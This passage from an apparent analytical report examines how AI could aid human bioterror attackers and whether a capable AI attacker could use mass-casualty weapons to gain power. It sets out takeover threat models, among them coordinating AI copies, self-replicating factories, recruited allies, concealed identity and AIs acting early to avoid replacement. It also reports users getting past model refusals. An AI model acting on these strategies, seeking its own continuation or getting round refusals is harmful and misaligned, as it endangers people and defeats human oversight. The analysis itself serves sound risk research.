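This is strong evidence that biological weapons are bad at winning wars, but much weaker evidence that they would be of little use to an attacker who wants people dead for its own sake. A general rejects a weapon that spreads unpredictably and may kill his own soldiers, but those risks would not deter someone who wants almost everyone dead and does not expect to survive.

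The states' technical record is more relevant to such an attacker. Most governments that tried never got an effective weapon, but most made only a small effort, and the two that invested heavily did develop the means to spread disease widely. The record is therefore limited evidence that a lone attacker would fail. Cross and Carus consider a massive deliberate release improbable mainly because nobody would benefit from one, except a hypothetical apocalyptic group. Their reassurance therefore depends more on the motive being rare than on the task being difficult.

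## AI in the hands of human attackers, 2023 to 2026

The ability to carry out a massive biological attack may spread faster than the wish to do so. Since 2023, anyone with an internet connection has been able to ask a capable AI model scientific questions. How much danger this adds depends on what stopped earlier attackers.

### What held earlier attackers back

Using a mass-casualty weapon requires scientific knowledge, practical skill, materials and a working organisation. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that extremists have lacked capability more than motivation. That is true of the groups that tried to use such weapons, but trained biologists have much of the capability and have hardly ever attacked anyone.

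Attackers ran into different obstacles. Aum had scientists and money, but it probably lacked harmful bacteria, and it was badly run. Islamic State drew 40,000 jihadists from around the Muslim world, but its mustard agent stayed weak. In a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Peter Bergen of the think tank New America also describes militants who tried to make the poison ricin in Britain, Germany and India between 2003 and 2025. None of them managed to use it.

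Whoever sent the anthrax letters had the knowledge, skill and materials, but killed only five people. Bergen points out that the gunman who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 killed about ten times as many, without training from a terrorist group. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the sender may not have been trying to kill many people.

For someone who already has the motive, the obstacles work like a chain:

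chance of success = knowledge × skill × materials × organisation

Each term is the chance of getting past that obstacle after getting past the earlier ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has a 30 percent chance at each of the four obstacles, and so an overall chance of 0.8 percent. If AI raises the first term to 90 percent, the overall chance triples, but only to 2.4 percent. If AI also doubles the second term, the overall chance reaches about 5 percent. Help with knowledge therefore matters most to people who already have a laboratory, supplies and discipline.

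### From the screen to the laboratory

AI has lowered the knowledge barrier first. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

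*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial in a real laboratory, found a much smaller benefit. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The others had the internet but no AI. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

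So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (a large advantage). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

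A common explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that frequent bad advice from the AI was another cause. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the records of one task. The original analysis had credited 56 AI users with choosing the right materials, and because only 12 of them succeeded, clumsy laboratory work looked like the main problem. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked.

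On that count, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41 percent, not 21 percent. The higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because people who avoided the AI's mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with AI now. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that security experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience to prevent misuse, because some kinds would need only basic laboratory skills.

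The trial did not test the other obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide from the police or buy anything that might raise suspicion. A real attacker would have neither advantage, but might have years instead of eight weeks. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the people who helped run the trial acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such studies overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

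Forecasters seem to expect the other obstacles to matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. A doubling would still be serious, but it is much less than fivefold, perhaps because novices would still lack materials and motive, or because experts and accidents could also cause an outbreak.

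### What developers concluded about their own models

AI companies became more worried during this period. In December 2025 OpenAI described one of its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. By September 2026 Anthropic had judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It released the model to the public only in a version with extra safeguards.

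In its assessment of an earlier 2026 model, Anthropic wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. This fits the chain of obstacles, since such attackers would already have much of what a novice lacks.

The companies know their models better than anyone else, but their risk assessments are judgements, not measurements of what attackers achieved. A company may be cautious because underestimating the danger would have such serious consequences, or may play down the danger because it wants to sell the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

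The most worrying users Anthropic has described were scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked researchers whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. There were five such cases, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Research that could support a weapon often also has a peaceful purpose, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building one. Still, most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled people than about novices.

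### A test of 27 models

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published a test of how often AI models refuse requests for help with terrorism. The group graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Each request was a single question with no follow-up. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes the test in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

About a third of the responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what a web search would find. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond public information at least once when asked about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

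Hadley regards these figures as a minimum, because a real user would keep asking. They also depend on which models the group chose. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the results varied widely between models. More importantly, the test measured only what the models would write, not whether a reader could have carried out the instructions. The laboratory trial suggests that many readers could not.

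Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of those people might have died even without the AI, since most terrorists before 2023 carried out attacks without it.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence from inside a terrorist group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studied the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports.

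Former members of both main factions said their leaders had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed their questions up to the units or to commanders. Foreign jihadists came to train selected commanders, and one session drew between 30 and 50 people. The factions asked AI about explosives, captured equipment and tactics, and used it to review attacks that had gone wrong. Trained users said they could often get an answer even when a model refused to help.

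A former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Another recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 men died, and said AI had helped the group learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

These accounts are good evidence that the factions used AI seriously, but weaker evidence that it made them much more effective. Former members may exaggerate, and any army that loses 60 men in one attack has reason to rethink its tactics. Juelich does not measure how much AI helped or claim that it made new kinds of attack possible. Some of her interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional.

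The interviews also suggest that AI has not yet removed the need for an organisation. Boko Haram needed trainers, laptops, paid accounts and a chain of command to use it well. A lone attacker could ask the same questions but would have no fighters to act on the answers.

### Whether the old barriers will fall

Bergen thinks terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens in a way that earlier militants could not. Past alarms about terrorists with such weapons helped take the United States into Iraq, and Bergen is critical of them, but he points to tools that did not exist then. In August 2026, for example, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which infect bacteria, not people. Terrorist groups also have educated members. Bergen and a colleague examined 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university,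 often to study science or engineering.

He also argues that this warning deserves more trust than those of 2002 because it comes from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. This argument is weak on its own because industry leaders, though they know the technology, also benefit when people believe their products are powerful.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, by contrast, argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Combating Terrorism Center, May 2026) that terrorists prefer cheap, simple, reliable tools and seldom work at the frontiers of knowledge. They think AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they found little evidence that it gives terrorists new capabilities. They add that money spent guarding against a hypothetical catastrophe is not available for other threats.

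Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian reached a similar conclusion two months later in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A failed experiment can expose a whole network, so groups have good reason to stay with what works. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but also to help the police, for instance by spotting suspicious purchases.

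Hadley agrees with most of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI is itself becoming cheap, simple and easy to adapt, so terrorists' preference for such tools is a reason to expect them to use it. Boko Haram's AI units are evidence for this, but they used AI to improve bombs and raids, as the sceptics would predict.

The preference for simple weapons could also change. Groups avoid biological weapons partly because they are difficult to make, and AI may make them easier. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that most groups also avoid them because they want political results and do not want to kill their own supporters, which AI does not change. They see more danger from cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no such supporters. These attackers aim only to kill, so any help with killing advances their whole plan.

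### Deadlier attacks and political results

For attackers with political aims, however, this evidence does not show that AI raises strategic effectiveness. The studies measured correct answers, finished laboratory tasks and models' willingness to help, and the former fighters described better raids. All of this bears on combat effectiveness, but none of it records a government giving way or a group taking power as a result. AI may make a threat more frightening, but the target still has to believe that giving in will make the attacker stop.

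If AI helps armed groups politically, it may do so through ordinary warfare. Guerrilla campaigns against soldiers have succeeded far more often than terrorist campaigns against civilians, and learning to attack with 20 fighters instead of 200 is useful in guerrilla warfare. Over several years, a group that lost fewer men might hold more territory. But former Boko Haram members described gaining stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks, not concessions from the Nigerian government.

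## Which limits would bind a capable AI attacker

Unlike Boko Haram's AI units, which answered to commanders who wanted to beat the Nigerian army, a capable AI attacker would answer to nobody and might have quite different goals. Nobody has observed such an attacker, so writers on the subject reason from strategy and from analogies with terrorists, conquerors and rogue states, and they disagree widely.

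### Three arguments about AI and mass killing

The AI risk researcher Carl Shulman made one of the most detailed cases for worry in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Biological weapons need less heavy equipment than nuclear ones, so they suit an attacker with great scientific skill but few other resources. Shulman argues that if an AI showed that it could kill most people on Earth, governments would have to treat it like a nuclear power rather than a criminal, and might hesitate to destroy the server farms it ran on.

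Shulman thinks the threat would give an AI significant influence and hold off many countermeasures, but he does not think it would be enough by itself to take over the world. He sees it as one of several tools, along with cyberattacks, threats to individual leaders, offers of valuable technology and alliances with human factions. The AI could also demand that people leave it alone while it builds machines that can survive without them, which would be easier to grant than most terrorists' demands. This would mostly be deterrence, like the bargain Aum might have tried to strike with a stockpile of sarin.

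Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, is more optimistic. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, argues that the damage an attacker can do depends on its relative rather than absolute power. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Barak accepts that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed if it had no rivals. He thinks people could survive one if the AI systems working for defenders had more computing power than it did.

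Barak also argues from the history of terrorism that killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing a thousand in many small ones, so the difficulty of an attack may rise faster than its death toll. A reader replied that the rarity of enormous attacks does not show this, because each additional death may do less for terrorists' goals. The reader also cited COVID-19, which did vast economic damage and may have started with a laboratory accident.

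Among the campaigns Pape studied, those that killed more people did not gain more, so most terrorists had little political reason to try to kill more. The rarity of huge attacks is therefore weaker evidence that they are hard than Barak suggests. But Aum wanted a catastrophe and failed to cause one despite spending years and a great deal of money, so difficulty must be part of the explanation.

RAND's 2025 report examined the narrower question of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started with the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. It could not rule out extinction by disease,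 but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

The team also found that deliberately heating the climate to an extreme degree could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as saying it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in doing so.

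Vermeer writes that in every scenario an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human help. Extinction is a much harder target than power. An AI that failed to kill everyone could still rule the survivors, though killing billions would not guarantee it any power.

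### Technical failure

Aum's bacteria harmed nobody, and most governments that tried to make biological weapons never got an effective one. A capable AI would, by definition, have the expert knowledge that many of these programmes lacked. Shulman notes that biotechnology is also much better today than it was for the Soviet programme, which had something like 50,000 people.

An AI attacker would still need people or machines to do the physical work. In the 2025 laboratory trial, most novices failed with or without AI, so an AI that had to act through inexperienced people might fail too, however good its instructions. Skilled staff or capable robots would remove much of this obstacle. Barak doubts that a lack of intelligence is attackers' main obstacle.

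Defenders' skill also matters. In the exchange under his post, Barak suggested that if 50 biologists' worth of intelligence went into an attack and 5,000 into preparing for it, the defenders would have a good chance. The reader thought the attacker's advantage might be well over 100 to 1 at some stage of technological development, in which case 5,000 would be too few. Neither had measurements to settle the question, and Barak said he was no expert in biology.

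This limit would therefore constrain a capable AI much less if it had access to good laboratories and defenders were unprepared. It would constrain the AI most if the AI could act only through words.

### Recruits, secrets and discipline

Human attackers have to rely on recruits, who may kill civilians against their leaders' wishes or inform the police, as two did in Chicago. Limiting a plot to a few people, as Aum did, excludes others with useful skills.

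An AI could use copies of itself in place of many human recruits. Copies don't need wages or friends, and they have no families to worry about. This matters most for an eliminationist aim, such as killing everyone, which offers human recruits little. Thousands of copies could work together on such a plan if they all shared the aim.

Different AI systems might want different things. Shulman says some AIs might prefer to act early because newer models would otherwise replace them. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that several hostile superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter replies that one of them might do better by helping people defeat the others in return for a larger share. Human conspirators are also tempted to betray each other, and nobody knows whether AI systems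 would resist that temptation better.

Any human helpers would bring the old problem back. Suppose, using invented figures, that each helper has an independent 2 percent chance of alerting the authorities. The chance that none of them does is

0.98^n

where n is the number of helpers. With 10 helpers it is 82 percent, and with 100 it is 13 percent. People who don't know what they are working on are less likely to report it, but they also can't use their judgement when something goes wrong. How far an AI escapes this limit depends mainly on how much of the work it can do without people.

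### Muddled motives

If Gwern is even partly right, many terrorists want friendship and status more than political change. Aum pursued sarin, an earthquake machine and seats in parliament within a few years. An attacker that planned consistently for a single goal could do much better than such groups.

However, an AI could be excellent at planning and still have conflicting aims, or an aim that no strategy could achieve. This report defines a capable AI attacker by what it can do, not by how sensible its goals are.

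Better planning by attackers could also prevent attacks. Barak thinks many large attacks, from Pearl Harbor to Hamas's attack of October 2023, would not have happened if those who launched them had predicted the outcome better, since most did not advance the attackers' objectives. If he is right, a capable AI with political aims would attack less often than human groups do, and would choose the occasions when an attack was most likely to advance those aims. The history of botched and pointless attacks would then be a poor guide to the rare ones it carried out.

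### How people would read its aims

Abrahms argues that attacks on civilians fail because people tend to infer extreme aims from extreme methods. This tendency might hurt an AI more than a human group. In the 2023 interview, Patel responded to the idea of a bioweapon threat by asking whether governments would rather lose most of their population than yield, since the AI's end goal would "obviously" be its own takeover. He inferred that goal from the threat, before hearing any demand.

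*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which officials, former officials and analysts played the American president's senior advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had caused it and were spreading around the world. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives. In all four sessions, the players wanted to attack the agents.

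The players also said they needed to understand a rogue AI's psychology better so that they could communicate with it. This suggests that people might listen to an AI that explained itself. Shulman imagines one arguing that it bears humanity no ill will and that treating people well would require little sacrifice. A very persuasive AI would have an advantage here over Aum, which made no demands. But Shulman also warns that people resist persuasion, and they would have good reason to resist it after a massacre.

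An AI escapes this limit only if its aims really are limited and it can convince people of that, or if it doesn't need to convince them. For example, an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have no limited aims for people to misunderstand.

### The need to be identified

An AI demanding a concession could use a digital signature to prove that all its messages came from the same source without revealing its location, much as the Unabomber used his secret number.

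Governments would still want to know who or what had attacked them. In the RAND exercises, the players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the cyberattack as an act of war and considered preparing to confront Chinese forces around Taiwan. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard.

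The example shows how much damage a mistaken accusation could do. Like a human attacker, an AI that wanted a war between two countries might gain by not claiming responsibility for its attack. But if it wanted to be left alone, it would gain nothing from a war over an attack blamed on someone else, and it would eventually have to make itself known.

Being identified harms an attacker less if its opponents still don't know where to strike. Police could find Asahara hiding in one building, but an AI might run in many places. Shulman nevertheless considers large server farms easy to identify, especially in the early stages, so an AI that needs them could be located even if it sent its messages anonymously.

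### Whether people could trust its promises

Terrorists have struggled to convince governments that concessions would end the violence, and an AI might find it even harder. Shulman concedes that people would find it difficult to know whether an AI's promise to treat them well was true. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, argues that people cannot make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they could neither enforce nor verify it. Any tools that the AI supplied for checking its promises would be suspect for the same reason.

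Finnveden doubts that humanity would credibly offer an AI a large share of future resources, so the AI might not trust a bargain either. It might then prefer to keep its weapon or attack first.

An AI's promises would become even harder to believe as its power grew. If people agreed not to interfere while it built robots, they would be letting it grow stronger. Cebul and colleagues found that power makes a state's promises less believable, and people would have even more reason to doubt an AI that was becoming impossible to resist.

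The prospect of more time to prepare can make a government more willing to give in to an AI, though. By the earlier inequality, a target gives in when C < (p − q) × H. Suppose a government thinks that refusing an AI's demand brings a 90 percent chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, while complying brings a certain loss of 30 and a 70 percent chance of the same catastrophe later. Complying reduces the expected loss from the catastrophe by only 20, which is less than the certain loss of 30, so the government should refuse. But if officials believe they could use the extra years to build defences that cut the later chance to 40 percent, complying reduces the expected loss by 50, and they should give in.

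These figures are invented, but they represent Shulman's answer to Patel. He describes a choice between dying for certain now and taking a chance on the future, with time to compete or catch up. A government might accept that chance without trusting the AI at all. The AI would have reason to refuse if it thought people would use the time well.

An AI might also earn some trust by handing over technology whose benefits people could check immediately, or by building up a long record of restraint. Shulman suggests that it might have a treatment for the disease it had released and offer the treatment to those who surrendered. They could then see that complying saved lives, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of a disease as a tool of coercion. They would still depend on the AI's goodwill afterwards.

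### Exposure to retaliation

Fear of punishment restrains some terrorist leaders, and actual punishment has ended many groups. Punishment may restrain an AI less. Shulman argues that training constantly creates and destroys copies of AI systems, so the resulting systems may care little whether any one copy survives. They might accept a mutually destructive war as long as some copies survived with the means to rebuild. Patel compares this to worker ants dying to save their queen.

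Indifference to retaliation would make an AI's threats easier to believe, but not its promises. It might also make governments more determined to strike first, because they could not deter the AI by threatening to retaliate.

Whether defenders could strike a capable AI effectively depends on the hardware it uses. Storing a copy takes only hard disks, but running a very large model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to find and destroy. A smaller version could run on fewer chips but would lose some of its abilities. Players in the RAND exercises considered responses ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They were unsure how best to attack, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI agents had spread as widely as they had in the scenario. That spread was a premise of the scenario, so the exercises are not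 evidence that a real AI could achieve it.

Governments also haven't settled what they would retaliate for. For a later report also called *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants on viruses designed with AI. The thresholds for deterrence and escalation were among the main issues that the participants' recommendations depended on.

### Land, electricity and chips

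Groups that took power had people who could hold ground and run courts, and the Taliban still needed the old government's civil servants. Unlike any human movement, an AI also needs electricity to keep running, and it needs one of the most complicated supply chains in the world to replace worn-out chips.

A deadly pandemic would threaten both. According to The Sociable, the RAND report found that after enough deaths, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". An AI trying to cause human extinction could not then hunt down the survivors, and one that wanted power would lose it.

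Shulman agrees that this is the main difficulty. His answer is a "seed", a small, flexible set of automated factories that could make machines faster than the old ones wore out, and so regrow a whole industry. He calls this a very extreme technological demand. An AI might invent the technology, but it would still have to build the first seed somewhere, probably with human help.

The reader who challenged Barak observed that an attacker need not kill everyone to become dominant. Suppose an AI controls 0.1 percent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 percent of everything its rivals hold. It would then control about two-thirds of what was left, but that holds only if its own 0.1 percent kept working after nearly everything around it had gone. A data centre that bought its power and spare parts from the other 99.9 percent, for example, would be worth very little without those suppliers.

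The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND has the order of events wrong. An AI that gained control of society first could have people do the work and kill them later, with billions of years to finish. This is a strong objection to treating the supply of electricity as a permanent protection. But it does not explain how the AI would gain control, and a mass-casualty weapon would be a poor way to do so if the AI still needed the people it threatened.

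| Limit | What happened to past attackers | Does a capable AI escape it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Most chemical and biological attacks killed few people | Largely | Laboratories, skilled hands or robots, and defenders' preparations |
| Recruits, secrecy and discipline | Informers, police and unruly members disrupted them | Partly | Whether copies share one aim, and how many people the AI needs |
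| Muddled motives | Many pursued confused or social aims | Probably | Whether its goals are coherent |
| Inference of extreme aims | Targets doubted that concessions would satisfy them | Probably not | Its real aims and its powers of persuasion |
| Need to be identified | Making demands exposed them to pursuit | Partly | Whether people can find its hardware |
| Believable promises | Few could show that they would stop | Mostly not | Its record, visible benefits and the value of delay |
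| Retaliation | Governments arrested, bombed or killed them | Partly | Spare copies and the means to rebuild |
| Land, power and supplies | Few could govern anything | Not without help | Human allies or self-sustaining machines |

An AI aiming only to kill could ignore the rows on extreme aims and believable promises, and would have no need to identify itself.

### Two chances multiplied

A simple calculation shows why improving the weapon may not settle the matter:

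chance of gaining power = chance of a working attack × chance of turning it into power

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human group has a 2 percent chance of carrying out a working mass-casualty attack and a 5 percent chance of gaining power from such an attack. Its overall chance of gaining power this way is 0.1 percent. If a capable AI raises the chance of a working attack to 80 percent and the second chance stays at 5 percent, the overall chance becomes 4 percent, which is 40 times higher. A 4 percent chance of an AI seizing power would be alarming, but the attacker would still fail 96 percent of the time, and most of those failures would kill a great many people.

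Making the weapon perfect would only raise the overall chance from 4 to 5 percent. Changing the chance of turning an attack into power makes a much bigger difference:

| Chance of turning a working attack into power | Overall chance if an attack works 2% of the time | Overall chance if an attack works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% | 40% |

Researchers have some evidence about the chance of a working attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to convert AI test results into estimates of the risk of attacks. No similar method exists for estimating the chance that a working attack would gain the attacker power, because there are almost no cases to start from. No non-state attacker has killed thousands with a chemical or biological weapon, let alone the billions in Shulman's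 scenario.

Only a long series of attacks could show that the chance of political success is very low. Rejecting a 5 percent chance at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take 59 independent failures in a row. Ten failures would rule out only rates above about 26 percent. Even then, the evidence would come only from human attackers, whose record may be a poor guide to an AI's chances.

The 5 percent in the example is therefore a placeholder, and the real figure could be higher or lower. A system clever enough to make the weapon might also be much better than Aum at bargaining, timing and finding allies. That would raise the figure, and it means the two chances probably rise together. But an attack that killed millions might lower the figure by uniting governments that distrust each other and destroying the economy the AI needed.

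For an eliminationist attacker, the calculation should use the attacker's own goal in place of "power". If the goal is to kill a very large number of people, a working attack achieves it almost by definition, so the overall chance of success is close to 80 percent. If the goal is to kill everyone, the chance is lower, for the reasons RAND gives.

### Acting alone, with allies or with robots

An AI with a weapon but no allies or robots would be in roughly the same position as Aum with a perfect stockpile. It might deter governments from attacking its servers, and perhaps extort money or buy time. It could not run a country, because officials would have no reason to keep obeying it once they thought they could safely stop.

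An AI that wanted to survive would need power-station workers and chip engineers to keep it running, so governments might reasonably doubt that it would carry out a threat to kill most of humanity. If it did not care about surviving, they would have more reason to believe the threat, but concessions would be worth less to it unless they served some other goal.

Allies could fill many of these gaps, and Shulman puts much of his emphasis on them. His main analogy is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors were too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone, and most of the fighters who overthrew it were local people with grievances against Aztec rule. Better weapons made the Spanish a natural centre for the coalition, and the Spanish later subjugated their allies as well.

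An AI might look for similar partners among countries that had fallen behind in technology, offering them advances in exchange for buildings, workers and protection. A country might accept because it feared that a rival would. Shulman also thinks an AI could need fewer allies than a human conqueror because it would make its allies' forces far more effective. He estimates that Iraqi losses outnumbered American losses by about 100 to 1 in the early battles of the American wars against Iraq, largely because American weapons were more accurate.

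Patel doubted that even a desperate government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. History supports him, since any government could learn from what happened to the conquistadors' allies before agreeing to a deal. But people do bargain with dangerous partners when the alternative looks worse, and an AI might hide its identity. Patel suggested that it could pose as a human criminal gang that wanted a server farm.

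Alliances also make a mass-casualty weapon less useful in one respect, because a disease that might spread to the AI's partners would threaten the coalition the AI depended on. The partners would probably value the AI's military and economic help more than its ability to kill most of the world's people. If such a coalition won, it would do so much as the Taliban and HTS did, by fighting, governing and waiting for enemies to weaken.

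An AI with enough robots to guard territory, generate power and make chips would not need anyone's compliance, so it would not have to make believable promises. Patel raised the Taliban's victory over a much better-armed opponent as a reason for doubt. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in Afghanistan and failed only to control individual people, under legal and moral constraints an AI might not share. He thinks AI would be especially good at controlling people because it could watch everyone at once through the cameras and microphones they already carry.

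Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* refers to this kind of brute force when it says that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. One comment on the LessWrong copy of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* goes further, claiming that a superintelligence could build self-replicating factories and so would not need bioweapon threats or a long war. If either is right, an AI could have a very high chance of turning an attack into power. But that would be because of the machines, and the AI might not need a mass-casualty weapon at all.

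The outcome then depends on who gets the machines first. Kokotajlo expects a real conflict to be messier than a single bioweapon strike, but he still thinks the outlook would be grim if the leading AI were hostile and governments trusted it. He worries that friendly AI systems six months behind it would lose. Tom Davidson replies that a six-month gap seems manageable, because building infrastructure on that scale would take years.
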